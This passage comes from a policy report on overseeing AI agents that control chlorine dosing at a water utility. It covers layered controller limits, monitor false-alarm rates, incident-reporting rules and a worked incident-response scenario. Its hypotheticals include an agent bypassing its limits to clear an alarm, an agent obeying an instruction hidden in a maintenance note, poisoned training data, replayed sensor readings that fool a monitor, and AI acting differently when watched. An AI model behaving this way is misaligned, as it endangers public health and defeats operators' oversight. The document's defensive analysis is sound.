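- the rule that blocked the change, or the person who approved it
- the chlorine level measured afterwards

The machines also need synchronised clocks. If the historian's clock is 90 seconds slow and the dosing pump responds 30 seconds after the agent's command, the combined log will show the pump acting a minute before the command, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent didn't cause it.

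A controller that rejects extreme set-points can still accept a harmful series of small changes. If the agent may raise the dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre each minute, it can add 1 milligram per litre in ten minutes without breaking that limit. A second limit of 0.3 milligrams per litre in any hour would stop it after three steps. The controller should enforce both limits itself, since Rao and colleagues cite concerns that AI systems may behave differently when they know someone is monitoring them. The model, harness, host and network layers in the October 2026 practices do not include the dosing pump or the chlorine analyser, so the plant has to add them.

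### False alarms and the price of avoiding them

A monitor that checks the tank every minute makes 43,200 checks in 30 days. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, staff will see about 43 false alarms. Suppose one real fault occurs in that time and the monitor catches such faults 95% of the time. On average, about 2% of its alarms will be real, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 43.2). The vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99.9% accurate on normal readings. Even if it caught every fault, only 2.3% of its alarms would be real.

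The utility can reduce false alarms in several ways, but most of them take time or miss more faults. For example, it could alert staff only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would almost never happen, but a dirty sensor tends to give one bad reading after another. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing at the next check. The 43 false readings would then form about 22 runs, and a quarter of those, or about five, would reach three readings and alert staff.

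It could also require a second sensor of a different kind to agree, or check less often. The table compares these options for the tank, assuming that the second sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of normal checks, catches 95% of faults and makes its errors independently. The last column accounts for the longest delay before the monitor reacts, during which the tank's level keeps rising at 2 points a minute.

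| Alarm rule | False alarms in 30 days | Share of alarms that are real | Highest safe alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, checked every minute | 43 | 2% | 81% |
| Three in a row, checked every minute | 5 | 15% | 77% |
| Two different sensors agree | 0.4 | 68% | 81% |
| One alarm, checked every 15 minutes | 3 | 25% | 53% |

The second sensor looks best for the tank, but the utility has to buy and maintain it, and the pair would miss about 10% of faults instead of 5%. A check every fifteen minutes would be far too infrequent for a tank that fills this quickly, but more than enough for a bearing that wears out over weeks.

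How many false alarms a plant can tolerate also depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm switches the tank to its old controller for an hour, 43 false alarms in a month would keep it there about 6% of the time. The utility might accept that loss of efficiency. If each alarm shut down the plant or woke an engineer, staff would soon look for a way to turn the monitor off.

### Evidence from working equipment

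Much of the published field evidence on AI that controls equipment comes from cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, reports live experiments at two sites, where the AI cut energy use by about 9% and 13%.

The safeguards in those experiments are relevant to the water utility's agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the AI adjusted a trusted controller's targets instead of operating the equipment directly. Engineers could enforce limits on the AI's actions outright. Limits on future sensor readings were harder to enforce because they relied on predictions, so the engineers added a safety margin. If no safe action remained, the existing controller took over. The energy savings show that an AI can be useful within such limits,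 but they are not evidence that the limits would catch a serious fault.

Documented cases are few, and reviewers disagree about which ones count. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes Google's data-centre cooling, where AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, and a system that tunes four gas turbines. The economics survey does not count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, and it describes the two-site cooling trials as experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

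A laboratory test gives more direct evidence that a monitor and a backup can prevent harm, though it used a robot arm rather than a plant. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), an attacker replayed old camera images to the robot's controller, which made the robot appear to be moving safely. The researchers used watermarking, which adds a small known signal to the robot's movements so that a monitor can check whether the images show it. If the monitor's confidence in an attack stayed above 90% for a set time, the backup stopped the robot. The robot came within 3 centimetres of a human arm in 20 of 30 runs without the backup, and never did so with it.

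Someone could attack a water plant in the same way by replaying old sensor readings. But the robot's backup only had to stop the robot, whereas the plant's backup would have to keep dosing chlorine without reliable sensor readings. The utility would need another source of readings, such as staff testing the water with a hand-held kit.

Alarm figures from AI monitors in working infrastructure seem scarce. The nearest evidence comes from CISA's paired red-team exercise, where the organisation with too many false alarms missed the intrusion, though the two organisations also differed in other ways. One of the detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested missed many attack readings, so a vendor should have to prove a 95% catch rate before a utility relies on it.

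### Vendors' access to plant data

Vendors and operators disagree about who should hold the data needed for monitoring. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data, and a utility that shares no data with its provider may end up with a poorly maintained model.

Operators have good reasons to hesitate before sharing monitoring data. CISA and its partners warn that pressure, flow and temperature readings can reveal what a plant is doing. If a vendor trains a model on those readings, the model may retain traces of them for longer than the plant would have kept the data. A foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's demands for data. A permanent connection for monitoring could also give attackers a way in. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data.

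The two sides could settle much of this by specifying what data the vendor needs. To calculate the PSI for muddiness, the vendor needs only the share of readings in each of the four bins. The utility could work out those four numbers each week and send them instead of all 672 readings. A vendor with forty such customers could compare them using 160 numbers a week. This fits the nine agencies' advice to send summaries out of the plant without giving outsiders standing access to it.

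Summaries can reveal a problem but not always its cause, so the vendor may need the full readings from the hours around a fault. The draft logging standard has sensible conditions for sharing them. VDE reports that an outside party would need permission, and would have to store the logs securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. The nine agencies also want the operator's data policy to cover where the data go and how the vendor encrypts and stores them.

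If a utility keeps its data in-house, however, its own staff must calculate the summaries correctly every week, and small utilities have the fewest people to spare. A regional body could do it for them, if they trusted that body more than they trust the vendor.

### Common methods and local limits

Some of NIST's workshop participants complained that they could not build one monitoring platform for all uses of AI because each use had its own way of calculating metrics. A shared standard could fix much of this. It could adopt NIST's categories, add functional safety, and require a set log format and synchronised clocks. ASTM's names for the monitor, switch and recovery function would work as well in a water plant as in an aircraft.

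Sectors could also share a method for testing monitors, which may be the most useful part of a common standard. The operator would run recorded plant data through the monitor, insert known faults, and report the number of false alarms, the share of faults caught and the time taken to catch them. A month of normal data would give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true average were 43 false alarms a month, most months would have between 30 and 56. The detection rate takes more work to establish. By the 3/n rule used for red-team trials, the monitor would have to catch about 60 inserted faults without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 5%. Those faults would have to be varied, and plant staff are the people who know which ones to insert.

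Each plant's engineers also have to set the limits, reaction times and safe states. The tank formula applies to any quantity that rises steadily towards a limit, but its inputs vary widely. Equipment that protects a power line may have only a fraction of a second to act, which is too little time to ask a person. A common standard could not make "stop" the safe state everywhere, and a single PSI threshold would not work either. A PSI of 0.23 may be normal in April for a river that turns muddy every spring, but it could mean a broken sensor in a process that should never vary.

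A common standard could still require every operator to record these figures and their sources. An auditor who knew little about water could then check the arithmetic (95 minus 12 is 83) and ask when someone last timed the valve.

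## What counts as an AI incident, and who must be told?

When a monitor or staff member finds a wrong chlorine dose, the utility has to decide whether it must tell anyone outside the plant. This often depends more on what caused the error than on how much harm it did, because legislators wrote most reporting rules for infrastructure with cyberattacks in mind. The EU AI Act's reporting requirement depends on the harm instead, and the American guidance of October 2026 is mainly about agents that exceed their instructions.

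### Four causes of one wrong dose

Suppose water with too little chlorine enters the mains for six hours, and 30 people need hospital treatment. An attacker may have caused this by altering the readings in the utility's historian that the vendor used to train the chlorine model. Or the utility may have switched to another river, and the model became less accurate without any attack. The AI agent may also have bypassed its limits and lowered the set-point to clear an alarm, or it may have followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a maintenance note.

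The table applies four definitions to these events. The first comes from the draft rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law, and the second from NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. The Article 73 column assumes that both AI systems are high-risk and that the AI Act's duties for such systems already apply.

| Cause of the wrong dose | CIRCIA draft (US) | NIS2 (EU) | AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | SI control incident (US) |
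|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker poisons the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drift with no attacker | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Agent changes the set-point uninstructed | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile text tricks the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the uninstructed agent counts in the last column, because the October guidance covers only agents and, as National Law Review notes, excludes actions that an attacker caused.

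### The American rule

Under the CIRCIA draft, an event counts only if it actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". It must also be substantial, for example by seriously affecting safety or operations, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The poisoned readings and the hidden instruction meet the first requirement, and the hospitalisation of 30 people should meet the second. Drift does not meet the first because nobody did anything unauthorised.

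The uninstructed agent is harder to classify because the draft definition does not settle whether its actions were authorised. The utility could argue that they were, since the agent used an account the utility had given it. CISA could reply that this authorisation did not extend beyond the agent's limits. CISA published the draft in April 2024, when few if any plants had such agents.

Under the draft rule, an operator would have to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident had occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. The rule would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that it would cover about 316,000 organisations in total, that CISA could issue subpoenas, and that operators would have to keep related records for two years.

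None of this is in force yet. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The final definition may differ from the draft, which critics called too broad and ambiguous, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026).

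Until then, CISA only encourages private operators to report. On 9 November it released a more detailed reporting form, with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. A utility might struggle to fit an AI agent that acted against its instructions into any of those categories.

### The European rules

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services offered through network and information systems. The definition doesn't require an attacker. The case of the uninstructed agent probably qualifies because the agent changed a setting without permission. Whether drift qualifies is arguable. The model ran as its vendor built it and the wrong number reached the controller intact, but a regulator could say that the service had lost its integrity.

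Under Article 23 of the NIS2 directive, a utility must report an incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage to other people. The utility must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to the national cyber response team or another authority that the government has chosen. NIS2 binds operators through each country's own law, so the details vary.

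The AI Act puts the main duty on the vendor. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The Polish newspaper article Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists the harms that qualify:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
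- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The link between the AI and the harm can be indirect, so a wrong dose counts even if a staff member read and approved the model's recommendation. The drift case also fits the European Commission's draft guidance, which, according to the law firm Hunton, includes significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour among its examples of malfunctions.

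A provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident. The deadline depends on the harm. It is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the utility becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which matters for drift because engineers may need weeks to confirm the cause.

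The word "irreversible" could mean that the two-day limit rarely applies. If the utility flushes the mains and restores safe water after three days, the disruption was serious but hard to call irreversible. The vendor would then have 15 days to report, because people fell ill. If nobody had fallen ill, it might not have to report at all, even though a whole town had no drinking water for three days.

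Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The utility can still return to its old dosing calculation at once, because that leaves the model unchanged. The utility must tell the vendor about the incident immediately, and then the authority. If the utility connected a paperwork agent to the set-points, it has become the agent's provider and must file the provider's report.

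The vendor appears to have no such duty until December 2027, when the AI Act's postponed rules for infrastructure begin. The European Commission took comments on its draft guidance and reporting template until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

Critics want that final version to cover failures with several causes. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system fails on one occasion. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes. If two vendors' systems at the utility together diluted the chlorine while each stayed within its limits, each vendor could conclude that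 the other had to report. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" gives an authority some basis for holding both responsible, but explicit guidance would be safer.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty could apply to the large AI company behind the agent, but not to the chlorine vendor. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

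| Regime | Who reports | To whom | Latest time | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Infrastructure operator | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule not published |
| NIS2 | Operator | National response team or authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | Binding through national law |
| Article 73 | Provider, usually the vendor | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for infrastructure | From December 2027 for infrastructure AI |
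| SI control incident | Developer or whoever runs the agent | NIST and NSA centres, and affected parties | No fixed limit | Voluntary guidance |

### Too few reports and too many

In the United States, no rule in the table would require anyone to report drift. Federal rules would still require the utility to tell its state drinking-water regulator by the end of the next business day if the chlorine entering the pipes fell below the legal minimum, but the utility would not have to mention an AI model. If 39 other utilities ran the same model, nobody would have to warn them.

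In the EU, a second directive on the resilience of critical entities partly closes this gap by requiring designated operators to report events that significantly disrupt an essential service, whatever the cause, generally within 24 hours. But no mandatory rule in the EU or the US requires operators to report a model that drifts without doing serious damage, perhaps because a night-shift worker notices the odd dose.

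Most near-misses also fall outside mandatory reporting. If the controller blocks an AI agent's set-point, for example, no one falls ill and the water supply continues. Under NIS2, operators can report near-misses voluntarily without taking on extra obligations. In the United States, the October guidance invites near-miss reports only about agents.

The tricked agent creates the opposite problem. An EU utility would have to send its cyber authority an early warning within a day and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. The vendor would file its own report. If the agent had leaked staff records, the utility would normally also have to tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours. One hidden sentence could lead to four reports with different forms and deadlines while the same few people were trying to make the water safe.

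Legislators have tried to reduce the duplication. Under Article 73, certain providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. CIRCIA allows an operator to report to another federal agency instead of CISA if that agency has an agreement to share the information with CISA. Officials have given few details about progress on those agreements. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that he had wanted CIRCIA to be the only reporting rule, rather than an addition to many others.

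### Channels for voluntary reports

A water utility that wants to warn others can already use WaterISAC. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have similar information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The members know their sector's equipment, but the centers deal mainly with threats, so a warning about model drift may have no obvious place in their systems. A warning about a fault in a model sold to both hospitals and water plants also has to pass from one center to another.

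The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with NIST's AI centre and the White House cyber director's office. In February 2026 a senior CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since.

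IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the existing centres to share information about AI threats. Small utilities would then not have to join a second organisation. The arrangement would work best if all the centres recorded the name and version of the AI model involved, so that they could match reports from different sectors.

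CISA has had a channel for reporting AI cyber incidents since January 2025. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes a 33-page playbook with a checklist for voluntary reports. The checklist covers what happened, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affected. CISA wrote the playbook after two exercises in which participants talked through responses to AI security breaches.

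One scheme from outside the regulators is the AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in October 2024 by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Organisations submit incidents, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with trusted members. The initiative grew out of a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI, so it suits incidents involving poisoned data or tricked agents better than drift.

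The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items a report can contain, seven of them mandatory, but does not require anyone to report. The OECD's definitions are broader than the AI Act's. An "AI incident" includes any disruption of critical infrastructure, not only an irreversible one, and an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Three days without drinking water would therefore be an incident, and the blocked set-point could be a hazard. The Commission says it is seeking to align with this framework. If the forms matched, a vendor would at least not have to describe the same event in two ways.

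### What the June 2026 executive order set up

The order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, not for AI incidents. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches.

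Other parts of the order provide for a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models. The order also directs CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It imposes no reporting duty, and its section on frontier models cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

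The administration named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". In practice, Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to CISA's existing disclosure platform, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Executive Gov, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

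The water utility could benefit if someone found a bug in the software that connects its agent to the controllers. Gold Eagle would be little help with drift, because a model trained on data from the wrong river has no bug to patch. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in hostile text is not an ordinary coding error either.

Democratic Senator Mark Warner said that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported. They were discussing vulnerabilities, but the same disagreement arises over incidents.

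### Aviation's near-miss system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which understands aircraft but doesn't regulate pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and remove identifying details before they add it to a public database or send out a warning.

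Pilots also have an incentive to report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and sends a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the past five years. Separate rules bar the FAA from using the reports as evidence for penalties unless there was an accident or a crime. NASA has received more than two million reports.

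AI has no equivalent system that combines a neutral recipient with protection from penalties. NIST's centre is the closest match for NASA, since NIST is not a regulator. But reports also go to the NSA, an intelligence agency, under the October guidance, which may deter companies, especially foreign ones. The guidance offers no immunity and, being voluntary, could not override liability law.

Copying the FAA's bargain would be difficult even with a new law. The FAA can offer leniency because it controls the penalty, whereas a water utility may fear a lawsuit from its customers more than a regulator. Anonymity is also easier in aviation, where thousands of similar flights take off every day. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an expert might identify one from a description of its agent.

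The effort could still be worthwhile. Suppose 40 utilities use the same chlorine model and each sees one serious error every five years, which makes eight a year. If one error in 50 injures someone, a system that collects only injury reports will receive its first after about six years on average. If utilities also report a quarter of the errors that hurt nobody, the system will receive about two reports a year, and the first will arrive after about six months on average. These reports wouldn't reveal the error rate, because nobody would know what share of errors went unreported, but they would give the other utilities time to check their models.

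### Fears about liability, secrecy and antitrust

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. CIRCIA partly addresses this by barring the use of required reports in lawsuits and, with some exceptions, preventing governments from basing enforcement on them alone. Investigators can still examine the underlying facts, so a utility's own logs could be used as evidence in court.

Operators who share information voluntarily rely on another statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its protections, which include exemptions from antitrust liability and public-records requests. Companies also keep any legal privilege or trade-secret protection for what they share. But the law covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so it probably does not cover a report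 that a model doses badly in cold, muddy water.

The law behind those protections lapsed twice in the year to September 2026. That month, Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported another short extension, and the law now expires on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a request from 35 business associations to extend it until 2035. Industry groups say the Gold Eagle clearinghouse also depends on the law. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how the clearinghouse will handle liability and confidentiality before they join.

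Infrastructure companies used to discuss threats in a federal council that gave them liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the charter of the council's replacement omits those protections. Errol Weiss, the hospital sector's security chief, said that companies had relied on them to speak candidly.

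Confidentiality is a reasonable concern because an incident report can reveal a plant's layout or a vendor's trade secrets. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict between keeping an agent's prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Giving the full record only to the people who must fix the fault, and a summary to other utilities, would resolve much of this conflict, as it would for red-team findings. NIST plans to examine reporting needs specific to AI but has set no deadline.

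Rivals who meet to discuss a vendor's failures could raise antitrust concerns if they end up fixing prices or jointly boycotting the vendor. But the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns, because the information is technical and has little to do with prices. Similar reasoning should apply to sharing information about drift, although the 2014 statement does not mention it. Utilities could reduce the risk further by sending reports to a neutral body and each deciding separately whether to keep the product.

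### Mandatory reports, confidential reports or both

The best argument for a mandatory rule is that companies have good reasons to keep their worst failures quiet. A voluntary system may attract reports mostly from careful operators, and a victim such as Services Australia should not have to depend on a developer's goodwill. The best argument against it is that a company facing a subpoena may let its lawyers write the report and disclose as little as possible. CISA could also receive more reports than it can usefully read, because the rule covers so many organisations.

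US aviation uses both mandatory and confidential reporting. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash, while near-misses can be reported to NASA in confidence. The same division would suit infrastructure AI, because serious harm is relatively rare and hard to hide, but a near-miss usually comes to light only if someone who noticed it is willing to report it.

Regulators may not need a new system for mandatory reporting. A water utility already has to tell its state when chlorine falls too low. The state could ask on its form whether an AI system set or recommended the dose and, if so, which model and version. It could then warn other utilities that use the same model, even when the cause was drift rather than an attack.

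## Who does what when an AI system fails?

A water utility can take its AI agent off the chlorine controls within minutes. The utility will probably need records held by the vendor to find out why the agent failed, and only the AI company that developed the underlying language model can repair that model.

### One failure, from alarm to restart

Suppose the AI company releases a new version of its language model, and the vendor's agent starts using it the same day. The utility's maintenance records still contain a note from April to keep chlorine low while a contractor cleans a tank. The old version ignored the note because the job was finished, but the new one follows it. Overnight, a storm fills the river with mud. The agent lowers the chlorine set-point to the bottom of its permitted range, which is too little chlorine for water this dirty.

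At 3:10 a.m. an analyser shows that chlorine has fallen to 0.3 milligrams per litre, close to the legal minimum of 0.2. The one person on shift confirms the reading with a hand-held kit. She doesn't yet need to know whether the cause is an attacker, the agent or a blocked pump. She blocks the agent's commands at the controller and switches dosing to the utility's old calculation. If that failed, she would set the pump by hand. She also closes the outlet of the treated-water tank, so the town draws on a second tank while she corrects the first.

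The agent could still do damage through the work orders it writes. By 3:30 the on-call engineer has suspended every account the agent uses in the plant and asked the vendor to stop it on the vendor's servers.

The utility then saves the controller's log, the analyser readings and the maintenance note. The vendor copies the agent's prompts and outputs, the documents it read and the commands it sent. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises responders to make such copies before they contain an incident. In a plant, responders have to deal with the chlorine first, which does little harm to the evidence because blocking the agent's commands deletes nothing. But the framework also lists resetting a model's memory as a form of containment, which would destroy evidence unless the vendor had already copied the memory.

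On Wednesday the vendor reruns the night's events with both versions of the model and finds that only the new one follows the note. The utility's staff explain that the cleaning ended in April. The utility then removes old notes from the records the agent reads and raises the lowest permitted dose for muddy water. The vendor makes the agent skip notes from finished jobs. The AI company can keep the old version available while it studies the change, unless it has already retired that version.

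The utility and the vendor test the repaired agent in a simulated storm, deliberately leaving in some old notes. The plant manager then returns the agent to service in stages. The agent first writes work orders, then proposes set-points for staff to check, and regains direct control only after several weeks of sound proposals.

| Step | Access needed | Who has it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
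| Detect | A chlorine reading that doesn't depend on the agent | Utility | Customers may notice first |
| Fall back | A switch at the controller and a working older method | Utility | The agent stays in control, or the pumps have no valid set-point |
| Contain | Every account the agent uses | Utility in the plant, vendor on its servers | The agent may carry on through another service |
| Preserve evidence | Plant logs, prompts and outputs, the model version | Utility, vendor and AI company respectively | Investigators can show what the agent did but not why |
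| Find the cause | A way to rerun the event on both model versions | Vendor, with the AI company's help | The utility has to guess |
| Repair or roll back | Notes and limits, the agent's software, the model | Utility, vendor and AI company respectively | The utility tightens the limits or leaves the agent off |
| Validate | A simulated plant and the repaired agent | Utility and vendor together | The next storm is the first real test |
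| Resume | Authority to accept the remaining risk | Utility | The agent may return without anyone deciding that it should |

The first two steps protect the public, and the utility has the access it needs to do both. An operator that can't complete them without phoning a supplier shouldn't connect an agent to its controllers.

### What three playbooks add

The base document is NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It replaced a 2012 edition that treated incident response as a separate cycle run by a separate team. Incidents were relatively rare then, and organisations usually recovered in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition spreads the work across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.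 Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the response. It recommends that staff share lessons as soon as they learn them instead of waiting for a final review.

The guide no longer explains how to carry out each task, because the details vary too much between technologies and change too often. It gives more guidance on authority, recommending that an organisation's policy name the roles allowed to disconnect or shut down equipment. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may be the ones who decide whether to shut down a critical service. At the utility, that could mean waking a director at 3:10 a.m., unless the policy gives the decision to whoever is on shift.

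The guide by Nelson and colleagues covers only cybersecurity events, so it doesn't cover drift in the chlorine model. It can cover an agent that breaks its limits, even without an attacker, because its definition of an incident includes violations of the organisation's own security policies. The guide would probably not count the Tuesday example as an incident, because the agent stayed within its limits and chose a permitted dose that was wrong for the weather.

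CoSAI supplies much of the missing technical detail. It sorts AI security incidents into five domains:

- data, such as poisoned training data
- models, such as theft or a hidden backdoor
- deployment, such as prompt injection
- infrastructure, such as a break-in to the servers that run the AI
- user interaction, such as the use of an AI system to write phishing emails

The deployment domain includes "rogue agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions. CoSAI's example is an agent that closes a curtain when someone says thank you, but the Tuesday failure would fit as well. Drift is harder to place, because CoSAI's summary counts it as a type of incident but none of the five domains includes it. The response plan also doesn't cover the chlorine model, since it applies only to language models, systems that look up documents for them, and agents.

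The part most useful to the utility matches containment to the system's design. For a plain language model, responders filter its inputs and outputs. If the model looks up documents, they quarantine the source, which on Tuesday night would have been the maintenance records. For an agent, they disable its tools and check its permissions.

CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities suits an office better than a water plant. In the table, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and the legal team advises. A water plant has no AI engineer on the night shift and can't wait for legal advice. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table, and a water utility should add the shift worker, with authority to act alone.

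CISA's January 2025 playbook covers a different task, getting outside help. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) lists AI providers, developers and adopters as its audience. The playbook's definition of an incident, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, covers harm to an AI system and to "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system". A pump controller that takes its set-points from the agent would arguably qualify. But the event must happen "without lawful authority", so the playbook excludes drift for the same reason the draft federal reporting rule does.

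The utility could reasonably use NIST's guide for its policy, CoSAI's framework for the technical steps and CISA's playbook for sharing what it learns. It would still have to write its own plan for running the plant without AI.

### What NIST heard at its May 2026 workshop

NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, in November 2026. Participants thought the usual response cycle might "fracture or be incomplete" for AI, according to the report as quoted by MeriTalk.

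Containment could fail because disconnecting one machine may leave the agent's accounts on other services open. According to ExecutiveGov, the report says that "authorization-scoped containment", in which responders withdraw an agent's permissions wherever it uses them, needs more attention. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also says that containment has to be based on what an agent is allowed to do instead of which network it is on. The utility's engineer could withdraw the agent's permissions in twenty minutes only because someone had listed its accounts in advance.

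Investigation is another. An AI system's outputs can vary, so an investigator who repeats an event may see nothing wrong. Suppose the new model follows the old note in only 5% of attempts. There would be a 36% chance that 20 reruns all looked normal (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and the vendor could honestly report that it had found no fault. By the 3/n rule used for red-team trials, the vendor would need about 60 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. It would also have to recreate the conditions, including the exact model version, instructions and documents. Lambros therefore wants organisations to capture these before an incident, in what he calls a "reproducibility envelope". James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike warns in the same collection of abstracts that AI infrastructure is often short-lived and unlogged.

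A neutral investigator might help when a vendor and an AI company blame each other. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, ExecutiveGov reported. It would presumably investigate only the largest cases, leaving a small town's chlorine failure to the utility and its suppliers.

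NIST is considering a two-part update to SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon explained that AI is the object of the first kind of incident and the subject of the second. They gave operational failures in critical infrastructure as an example of the second kind, so Part B could cover the Tuesday failure as well as drift.

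Whoever responds first won't know which part applies, so both parts would need to start with the same steps. NIST also plans to look at its guidance on keeping logs and sharing threat information, and to set up a standing group of interested organisations. According to MeriTalk, it has set no deadlines for this work.

The workshop is weaker evidence about plants because none of the speakers or panellists NIST listed came from a utility, hospital, bank or railway, though NIST did invite critical infrastructure partners to attend.

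### What contracts should settle in advance

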